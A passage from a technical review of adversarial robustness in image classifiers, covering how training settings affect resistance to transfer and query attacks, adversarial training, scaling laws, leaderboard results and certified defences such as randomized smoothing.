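For example, suppose the loss gap c is 1 and the gradient norm is 5. (These are illustrative round numbers, since the gap can't exceed 0.69 with the usual log loss.) If the loss did not curve, an attacker would need a perturbation of at least 1/5 = 0.2. The lower bound is 0.2 − 10/125 = 0.12 at a curvature of 5, and 0.2 − 5/125 = 0.16 at a curvature of 2.5. Halving the curvature seems to force the attacker to change the image by a third more.

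Most of that gain comes from the simplification of the formula. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give the tighter lower bound from which they derived it:

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

This gives a bound of 0.183 at a curvature of 5. Halving the curvature to 2.5 raises the bound by only 4%, to 0.191, while halving the gradient norm instead would raise it to 0.306. In this example, the size of the gradient matters much more than the curvature.

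The upper bound equals the lower bound only when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the average alignment between the two directions was 0.43, where 1 means they are the same. With that alignment and the tighter upper bounds, the smallest perturbation in the example lies between 0.18 and 0.33 for the more curved loss and between 0.19 and 0.38 for the less curved one. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the bounds alone which network is harder to fool.

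The result also describes only the case where curvature changes and everything else stays fixed, whereas a new learning rate can change the loss gap and the gradient too. Ma (2023) offers a gradient-based explanation in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*. Networks trained with SGD had about the same clean accuracy as those trained with Adam or RMSProp but were far more robust to changes in the input. They also had smaller Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change with its input. For linear models, Ma shows that l2 robustness is inversely proportional to the norm of the weights. A linear model's scores have no curvature, so training can alter robustness without altering curvature.

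A network with a small gradient at the image can still be vulnerable. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that if the curvature is high, the gradient can grow quickly a short distance away, and slightly larger perturbations then succeed. Attacks that rely on the gradient at the original image may miss these perturbations and make the network look more robust than it is.

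Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provided the best evidence that curvature itself matters by lowering it on purpose. They trained an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs with a penalty on how much the input gradient changed over a short distance. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, at an l∞ budget of 8/255, rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. A gradient-free attack was no more successful than PGD against a wider network trained this way, so misleading gradients probably don't explain the gain. But the penalty acts directly on curvature in the input, and nobody has shown that changing the learning rate affects that curvature similarly.

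Zimmer and Karame apply the bound to query-based attacks because, they argue, these attacks estimate the gradient. But Square Attack, the one they use, searches at random within an l∞ budget. The theorem concerns the l2 distance to the closest adversarial example, not the number of random squares an attacker must try before finding one. A more distant boundary should make the search harder, but only experiments can show by how much.

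### Why transferred images can miss a less smooth target

How much a transferred perturbation raises the target's loss depends on the cosine similarity between the gradients of the target and the substitute, or surrogate. The similarity is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a small step in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by roughly the cosine similarity times the norm of the target's gradient times the length of the step.

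In the earlier example, the loss gap is 1 and the gradient norm is 5. Ignoring curvature, an attacker with the target's own gradient needs a step of 0.2. An attacker using a surrogate whose gradient has a similarity of 0.25 to the target's needs a step of 0.8. If the similarity is zero, the surrogate's gradient gives no useful direction. If the target isn't smooth, its gradient turns quickly as the image changes, so a direction that works at first may stop working before the image crosses the boundary.

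Zimmer and Karame measured these similarities on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They used one surrogate, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, and varied the target's learning rate. At high learning rates, the median similarity was around 0.25, well above the roughly 0.02 expected for two random directions in 3,072 dimensions. At the lowest learning rates, it was close to zero.

They also offer a proposition that a less smooth target lowers an upper bound on the probability of transfer. Their formula doesn't support this. The target's contribution to the bound is

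ξ / (ℓ − εb(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²),

where ξ is the target's average loss, ℓ its smallest loss on any wrong label, b the largest norm of its input gradient, S the highest gradient similarity between the two models, σ the target's largest input curvature and ε the budget. A less smooth target has a larger σ, which makes the denominator smaller and the bound higher. The bound can fall only if another term outweighs this, and Zimmer and Karame's argument relies on S.

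S also has a modest effect on the formula. If S fell from 0.25 to 0, the factor in brackets would drop from 1.79 to 1.71. S is the highest similarity over all inputs, so the median is only a rough guide to it. The proof therefore adds little to the evidence for this link, which comes mainly from the measured fall in similarity and the attack results.

### What happens when the learning rate changes

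For these attacks, Zimmer and Karame used 1,000 test images and an l∞ budget of 8/255. Their transfer-based attacker used the Common Weakness attack with ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with default settings. This attack searches for a perturbation that raises the loss on all the surrogates and lies in a flat region of high loss, because such perturbations tend to transfer better. The query-based attacker used Square Attack with 500 queries.

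The default network used a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128. Training ran for up to 200 epochs with early stopping, and the learning rate fell gradually. Zimmer and Karame varied one setting at a time and averaged three runs for each value. The table shows part of the learning-rate sweep for single models.

| Dataset | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under queries |
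|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| | 0.0008 | 87% | 39% | 21% |
| | 0.002 | 91% | 15% | 20% |
| | 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| | 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |
| ImageNet | 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| | 0.002 | 56% | 21% | 23% |
| | 0.01 | 65% | 14% | 30% |
| | 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |
| | 0.4 | 67% | 11% | 31% |

The learning rate has a large effect on accuracy under transfer attacks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy moves the other way, so it can't explain the effect. Nearly all of the effect appears below a learning rate of 0.01. On ImageNet the direction is the same, but the trade-off is much less attractive, because lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raises accuracy under transfer attacks by 9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 22.

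The query results need more caution because the default CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under Square Attack varies across the four single-setting sweeps. It is 26% in the learning-rate sweep, 28% in the weight-decay sweep, 29% in the momentum sweep and 34% in the batch-size sweep. The fall from 26% to 13% is larger than this variation, but most of the differences among learning rates from 0.0008 to 0.4 are not.

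Part of that fall comes from images that the network misclassifies before the attack. Among images it initially gets right, about 27% survive the queries at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 16% at 0.0001. The low clean accuracy could also mean that the network trained at 0.0001 stopped before reaching any minimum, in which case its behaviour would reflect incomplete training as well as the sharpness of the solution.

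An attacker who can use both methods succeeds whenever either one works, so the network's accuracy against that attacker is at most the lower of its accuracies against the two methods. By this measure, the best learning rate for a single CIFAR-10 model was 0.0008, which gave an accuracy of at most 21%. The 48% accuracy at the lowest learning rate applies only to an attacker who cannot query the network.

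### Weight decay, momentum and batch size

Zimmer and Karame conclude that lower weight decay, lower momentum and larger batches also help against transfer attacks. They recommend higher weight decay, lower momentum and smaller batches against query-based attacks. For single CIFAR-10 models, the evidence is much clearer for transfer attacks than for query-based ones. The table compares each setting's default with the tested value that gave the highest accuracy under transfer attacks, except for momentum, where it compares the default with 0.8.

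| Setting | Change from default | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0005 to 0.000004 | 95% to 87% | 0% to 41% | 28% to 26% |
| Batch size | 128 to 2,048 | 95% to 91% | 0% to 27% | 34% to 28% |
| Momentum | 0.9 to 0.8 | 95% to 95% | 0% to 0% | 29% to 28% |

The 41% accuracy for weight decay is an isolated peak. Accuracy was 27% at half that weight decay and 18% at twice that, so a developer couldn't count on getting 41% again. Very high weight decay, which should have helped against query-based attacks, reduced accuracy to 16%, probably in part because clean accuracy also fell.

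Varying momentum between 0.8 and 0.95 made no real difference to single models under either attack, just as momentum had made none to the small digit networks that Burkard and Lagesse tested. But *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) compared SGD with and without momentum in ordinary CIFAR-10 training and found an effect. On a score that combines results over a range of attack budgets, momentum slightly raised robustness to l∞ attacks, from 0.02 to 0.06, and slightly lowered robustness to l2 attacks, from 0.17 to 0.15.

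### Several models instead of one

The learning rate had the largest effects when Zimmer and Karame averaged the logits of several networks. In one setup, a deep ensemble, all the networks trained on the full dataset but started from different random weights. In another, each network trained on a separate part of the data, as might happen when several organisations train together without sharing their records.

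At the default learning rate, a deep ensemble of seven networks had 40% accuracy against query attacks, compared with 26% for a single model, but still almost none against transfer attacks. Its members were trained in much the same way as the attacker's surrogates. At the same learning rate, seven networks trained on separate random parts of the data reached 63% against transfer attacks and 41% against query attacks. Clean accuracy fell to 86% because each network saw only a seventh of the data. Zimmer and Karame attribute the gain in robustness to greater differences between the networks' gradients, which make it harder for one perturbation to fool them all.

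The largest improvements, 64 percentage points against transfer attacks and 28 against query attacks, came from networks trained on separate random parts of the data. With three such networks, lowering the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 2% to 66%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased accuracy under query attacks from 20% to 48%. A single model gained at most 49 points against transfer attacks and 16 against query attacks.

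### Tuning for both attacks at once

Zimmer and Karame also searched for settings that resist both attacks. They used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps the best settings found so far, combines and alters them, and tests the results. Their two objectives were high clean accuracy and a high score on the lower of the two robust accuracies. They ran the algorithm for five generations of 20 configurations each, then chose the most robust result that lost no more than about 5 points of clean accuracy.

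| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned single model | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Tuned deep ensemble of seven | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five tuned models, separate random data | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Three tuned models, separate uneven data | 90% | 51% | 47% |
| Adversarially trained model | about 86% | about 69% | about 68% |

The last row follows from the differences Zimmer and Karame report between their tuned models and adversarial training. The tuned single model's weaker result is 30%, while no learning rate in the earlier sweep had a weaker result above 21%. But that 30%, scored under query attacks, is within the range the default network scored in different sweeps. Tuning therefore removed much of the weakness to transfer attacks without clearly improving resistance to query attacks. Choosing the best of 100 noisy results also tends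 to exaggerate how good that result is.

The tuned single model's settings are surprising given the results of the sweep. Its learning rate was 0.13, slightly above the default, but its batch size of 1,024 and weight decay of 0.00002 made η/B about a sixth of the default and ηλ about an eighteenth. This fits the idea that the settings act through these combined quantities. It also means a developer can gain resistance to transfer without a low learning rate. Among the four tuned arrangements, the best learning rate ranged from 0.0017 to 0.14.

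Adversarial training protected models far better than tuning did against query-based attacks, and also better against transfer attacks. Zimmer and Karame argue for tuning mostly because it takes less computation. Their recommended settings needed 41 epochs on average, compared with 186 for the defaults, while adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model. This comparison leaves out the 100 training runs used to search for the settings, which a developer would have to repeat if the settings did not work for a new network or dataset.

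### What a better-informed attacker could do

All ten surrogates had default settings, so the experiments can't separate two explanations for the resistance to transfer. A network trained at a low learning rate may be hard to attack from any surrogate because its loss is less smooth. Or it may resist only because it differs from surrogates trained at a high learning rate. An attacker who suspected the second explanation could train new surrogates at a learning rate of 0.0001 and repeat the attack.

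Training the surrogate at a low learning rate would restore much of the attack's success if networks trained that way have similar gradients, but the resistance would remain if each settles into a different sharp minimum with its own gradients. Zimmer and Karame didn't test such surrogates, and their similarity measurements also used a surrogate trained at 0.1. The same question applies to the models trained on separate data, since an attacker could divide a dataset in the same way. Burkard and Lagesse's tuned digit network gives reason for caution, because it resisted most images made on another network but not a new attack on itself.

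Zimmer and Karame ran no white-box attacks. Their query-based attacker was limited to 500 attempts, compared with 10,000 in Square Attack's standard schedule, so an attacker allowed more attempts would probably do better. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had 0.0% accuracy under a white-box attack, 20-step PGD, with the same dataset and perturbation budget. The default network's 26% accuracy under Square Attack therefore probably reflects the attacker's limits more than the network's robustness.

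One-step attacks can't settle the question either. At half that budget, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinary network classified 38.0% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Yao and colleagues used the one-step attack to find that small batches raise accuracy to 30%. They report that a ten-step version made no difference in that comparison, but it cut accuracy on another of their CIFAR-10 networks from 15% to 4%. Running PGD with many steps and restarts across the whole range of learning rates would show whether any of these settings moves the nearest adversarial examples farther away or only makes them harder for a limited attacker to find.

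## Tuning methods that train for robustness

Adversarial training also needs tuning, because it adds several settings to the ordinary ones, such as learning rate and weight decay. Poor settings can reduce a network's robustness by more than a newer training method would improve it.

### One training step

Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. Finding that perturbation exactly is impractical for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack, usually PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, a typical training step goes like this:

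1. The program takes a batch of images, often 128, and changes every pixel by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. It runs ten steps of PGD, each of which moves every pixel by 2 and keeps the total change between −8 and 8.
3. It keeps the altered images fixed, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, using the original labels, and updates the weights.

The number and size of the attack steps have to suit the budget. A pixel that starts at −8 needs eight steps of 2 to reach +8, so ten steps can cross the whole allowed range but three can't. The extra steps also make the method slow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

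Besides the training budget, the number of attack steps and the step size, two settings control how much the attacked images count. One is the share of each batch that the program replaces with attacked images. The other appears in TRADES, a widely used variant from 2019, which minimises

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where D measures how far the attack moves the network's output probabilities. A larger β puts more weight on stable outputs and less on correct labels for unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5.

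### The best attack settings vary with the data and the network

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied the perturbation budget used in training and the share of training images that were attacked. They used a small LeNet-5 on MNIST and a ResNet-32 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. After ordinary training, the LeNet-5 classified 17.6% of test digits correctly under PGD at an l∞ budget of 0.3, and the ResNet-32 classified 0.4% correctly at a budget of 0.03.

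Duesterwald and colleagues combined five training budgets with ten shares of attacked images and trained each of the 50 combinations ten times. Robust accuracy tended to rise with both settings at first, but fell sharply when the budget was large and most or all of the images were attacked. They attribute the fall to the networks' limited size, which is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that very small networks could learn nothing useful against PGD.

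Duesterwald and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against the two settings. The surfaces for MNIST and SVHN had different shapes, with several separate peaks and valleys for SVHN, so the best settings for one network were a poor guide to the best settings for the other. The fine detail of the surfaces is less certain because the plots interpolate between 50 measured points and include only five values for the training budget.

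They then searched for the settings with the highest robust accuracy, with and without a limit on how far clean accuracy could fall below that of ordinary training. The table shows the best results from a 50-trial grid search.

| Dataset | Limit on lost clean accuracy | Share attacked | Training ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 86% | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
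| MNIST | 1.6 points | 49% | 0.22 | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| SVHN | None | 48% | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 22% | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, the limit cost less than 2 points of robust accuracy and saved almost 15 points of clean accuracy. A developer who looked only at robust accuracy would have given up those 15 points for very little. (The MNIST network overshot its limit slightly on the test images.)

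The training budget need not equal the budget the developer wants to resist. Without a limit, the best training budget for MNIST was 0.49, although the test used 0.3. A budget of 0.49 lets an attacker turn almost any digit nearly grey, but 14% of this network's training images were unaltered.

### Training for longer can make a network less robust

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training length matters far more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, where developers usually train for as long as they can. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8%, soon after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. By epoch 200 it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting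 and found it on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | l∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The exact size of the fall on ImageNet is uncertain, because the final accuracy varied by about 9 points over the last five epochs.

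The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best under attack during training. It also changed how newer methods compared with plain PGD training. TRADES had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under attack on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain PGD training by stopping early, with the same architecture and attack. When they trained with TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%.

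Choosing the best version of a model by its accuracy on the test images can slightly inflate the reported accuracy. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training. A ResNet-18 chosen this way reached 53.1% accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% of the version that did best on the test images.

Other common remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. When training ran to the end, the best penalty on large weights gave 47.0%, blanking out a patch of each image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Smoother learning-rate schedules lowered the peak without preventing the decline. Wider networks were more robust but also overfitted. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With early stopping and 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the same kind of network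 reached 59.8%.

### Ordinary settings can outweigh the choice of method

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings used in 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. The papers had compared their methods without accounting for these differences.

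Pang and colleagues tested this by changing one setting at a time, with an l∞ budget of 8/255 and no extra data. The WideResNet-34-10 in the table has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

| Change | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 0.0005 to 0.0001 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1% to 85.9% | 56.6% to 49.5% | 52.2% to 46.4% |
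| Batch size, 128 to 512 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1% to 86.3% | 56.6% to 50.2% | Not given |
| Same, with learning rate scaled up | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1% to 86.5% | 56.6% to 55.5% | Not given |
| Optimizer, SGD to Adam | ResNet-18 | 82.5% to 83.2% | 53.6% to 48.9% | 48.5% to 44.0% |
| Ending the training attack early | ResNet-18 | 82.5% to 86.5% | 53.6% to 52.7% | 48.5% to 46.6% |

Weight decay had the largest effect, but a developer who tuned for clean accuracy could pick 0.0001 and lose 6 or 7 points of robustness without noticing. Burkard and Lagesse had found no significant effect from weight penalties in ordinary training. In adversarial training, low weight decay made the network learn faster at first and overfit sooner. But overfitting doesn't explain the whole difference, because a weight decay of 0.0005 still did better when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting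 began.

The batch-size results support the idea that batch size and learning rate act largely through their ratio. Quadrupling the batch size alone led to a drop of 6.4 points. Quadrupling the learning rate as well, which keeps the ratio the same, reduced the drop to 1.1 points. The result for Adam agrees in direction with Burkard and Lagesse's digit networks and with Ma's comparison of optimizers, but Pang and colleagues report only one learning rate for Adam, and another might have done better.

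The last row of the table shows why the choice of test attack matters. Ending the training attack soon after it succeeds gives the network easier examples. This raises clean accuracy by 4 points, with little loss of robustness when measured with PGD. The loss is about twice as large when measured with AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

Smaller adjustments made little difference. Gradually raising the learning rate or the training budget at the start had almost no effect. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident, added between half a point and one point. Pang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated runs, so effects this small could be due to chance.

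Their results also show how settings can reverse a ranking of methods. The next table gives the accuracy of WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack when only the method and the weight decay vary.

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

TRADES is about 2 points better than plain PGD training at either value. But its inventors used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain PGD training. With those settings, TRADES scores 50.9% and plain PGD training scores 52.2%, so TRADES appears worse. Early stopping was therefore only part of the reason that plain PGD training caught up with TRADES in Rice and colleagues' comparison.

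### Settings that change during training

A fixed weight decay can be too weak at one stage of training and too strong at another. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, recompute it at every step t:

λₜ = c · ‖∇L‖ / ‖θ‖.

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and c is a constant that the developer chooses. The pull of weight decay has size λₜ‖θ‖, so it equals c times the size of the loss gradient. At c = 0.022, the value chosen for CIFAR-10, the pull is 2.2% as strong as the gradient throughout training. A fixed weight decay is not tied to the gradient, so it can dominate once the gradient becomes small.

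Ghiasi and colleagues found that switching from fixed to adaptive weight decay raised a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 50.0%, and its clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. Robust accuracy also rose by 0.5 to 6.9 points on the other five datasets they tried. The comparison seems fair in one respect, because they tried up to twice as many values for the fixed weight decay as for the adaptive one.

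Ghiasi and colleagues' fixed-decay baseline is surprisingly weak. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, a much smaller network, reached 48.5% robust accuracy with fixed weight decay. Ghiasi and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images and lowered the learning rate smoothly, which Rice and colleagues had found reduces peak robustness. Adaptive weight decay may therefore be making up for a poor schedule, and if so, it would help less with a well-tuned one.

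To save time, some developers train a network on clean images first and attacked images afterwards. They can also change settings between the two stages. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tested whether the stages should share the same learning rate, momentum and batch size. They trained 19,208 configurations on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, using about 50,000 GPU hours.

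Allowing separate settings for the clean and adversarial phases of training reduced the best clean error by 9% on average and the best adversarial error by 5%. These are relative reductions, so a 5% cut lowers an error rate of 50% to 47.5%. Mendes and colleagues report cuts of up to 80% in clean error and 43% in adversarial error in extreme cases where a developer would otherwise have carried unsuitable settings from the clean phase into the adversarial one. The networks that gained most used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase, which makes sense because the weights need only small adjustments by then.

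Even the average gains may be slightly too high. Using separate settings increased the number of configurations from 320 to 2,560, including the original 320, so the best result couldn't get worse. With eight times as many runs to choose from, some improvement would appear by luck.

The larger search also takes a lot of computation. Mendes and colleagues reduced this by testing many settings with short attacks and only the promising ones with 20-step PGD. On ImageNet, errors after training with the short attacks correlated above 95% with errors after the full version, but on the other datasets the correlation fell as low as 53% for one-step attacks at larger budgets. Their method found equally good settings up to 2.1 times as fast as the same search without short attacks.

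### Gains from data, model size and computing power

Tuning alone improves adversarial training, but not enough to match the best published results. Pang and colleagues' best network without extra data reached 54.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The top CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, have scored well above that for years. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a WideResNet-70-16 from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) at 65.9%. By 2023, a network of the same size had reached 70.7% by training on synthetic images from a generative model.

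Adding training data seems to improve robustness more than widening the network, although the evidence comes from two studies that used different networks and attacks. Pang and colleagues doubled the width of a WideResNet, changing nothing else, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 1 point. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 training images, and the best accuracy of a ResNet-18 under PGD rose by 6.5 points.

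Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects together. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of varying quality, which they scored by FID, a measure of how far a set of synthetic images differs statistically from real ones. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used. With perfect synthetic images it has the form

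loss = A/Nᵖ + B/D^q + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E remains however large both become. Worse images raise both B and E, so poor data slows progress and also lowers the final limit.

The law gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size and data. With good synthetic images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computing should make each roughly ten times larger. By this standard, the best earlier network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same amount of computing on a network with 79 million weights and more images, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.7% to 71.6%.

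That first point came from settings, because the amount of computing stayed the same. Reaching 73.7% took more computing, with a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million different synthetic images. Tuning contributed here as well, since Bartoldson and colleagues had searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each dataset size.

### A ceiling near 90%, and images that change class

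According to the fitted law, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs then available. Their best network had taken just over 10²¹. The exact figures are very uncertain because the estimate extrapolates the law to almost a billion times more computation, and it assumes the same architecture and training method. Even if the estimate were wrong by a large factor, though, the required computation would still be far beyond what is practical.

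To see why a ceiling might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. They averaged about 64% correct. If they had also classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, which nobody tested, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the ceiling from the scaling law.

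An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some had become too ambiguous to identify. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, and the image seemed to show a different object. Those images are not adversarial examples under the definition that requires the true class to stay the same.

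A budget of 8/255 is therefore not always small enough to preserve the class, at least when the attack targets a robust network. Attacks on ordinary networks tend to add what looks like noise, but attacks on robust networks more often have to add features of another class. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The raters could still recognise the images in the other 1,902 failures, 72% of the total.

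This study is too small to estimate the human limit precisely. All three raters worked on the project, and the test included only images that had already fooled the network. The raters were much more accurate on the unaltered versions, so the attack did make the images harder for people. But the two estimates near 90% could agree partly by coincidence.

### The best current results

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of 186 robust models from RobustBench, the newest of which dates from 2024. The table shows the most robust model in each of four categories. All four models use MeanSparse, a method applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features.

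| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | l∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | l∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 37.9% |

Under attack at the l∞ budgets, the models still misclassify 24.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 37.9% of ImageNet images. These totals include the images they misclassify unaltered, 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and 21.2% on ImageNet. The attack adds the remaining 18.3 and 16.7 points. Bartoldson and colleagues' check suggests that the attack may have changed the true class of some CIFAR-10 images.

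The order at the top of the leaderboard changes over time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first of four entries on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the ranking comes from an earlier version of the list. The two leading models differ by less than 2 points.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a slightly higher figure, 76.6% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, without any adversarial training. Its network behaves randomly, so the gradient differs each time an attacker computes it. The test used a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 random draws at each step. This result should not be ranked with the models in the table, because a randomized network requires a different test. An attacker who averaged more draws or designed an attack for this network might succeed more often.

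Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained model of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models' accuracy on these images was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet at the l∞ budgets. Every ImageNet match was exact, but about half of the 184 matches overall used a similar architecture because no published figure existed for the exact one.

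All these results hold only for small budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step adversarial training had 47% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, 33% at 12/255 and 22% at 16/255. At 32/255 it had 11%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing.

### Guarantees within a radius

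Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues trace the interest in proofs to the many defences that stronger attacks had broken. A certificate proves that no change within a given distance of an image can alter the classifier's label. Exact proofs are often too slow for large networks, so most methods use approximations that never certify a vulnerable image but may fail to certify a secure one.

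Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest approximations, replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed. Certified training minimises the loss for the worst scores these bounds allow, rather than the loss on images that an attack has found.

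The intervals are usually wider than they need to be. Suppose two units output the same number, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The excess builds up from layer to layer. Training can keep the intervals narrow, but only by restricting the weights, which tends to lower clean accuracy. The training budget and the weight on the certified loss control that trade-off, much as ε and β do in adversarial training.

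Randomized smoothing works differently and can use any network. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, and p is above one half, then no change with an l2 norm smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.977 becomes about 2.

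The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. The label's probability falls fastest if the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement. Even then, it falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r equals R. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It covers only whether the label changes, so an incorrect label can also be certified.

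The noise level σ is the main setting. R grows in proportion to σ if p stays the same, but more noise makes the image harder to recognise, so p falls. Suppose an image lies in the middle of a band that belongs to its class, with each edge a distance of 1 away. At σ = 0.5, about 95% of the noisy copies stay inside the band, and the certified radius is 0.85. At σ = 1, only 68% do, and the radius shrinks to 0.48. At σ = 1.5, more than half fall outside, and with two classes the smoothed classifier misclassifies even the unaltered image.

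Too little noise also limits the guarantee, because the developer has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. At σ = 0.1, the method can therefore certify a radius of at most 0.38, although the edge of the band is 1 away.

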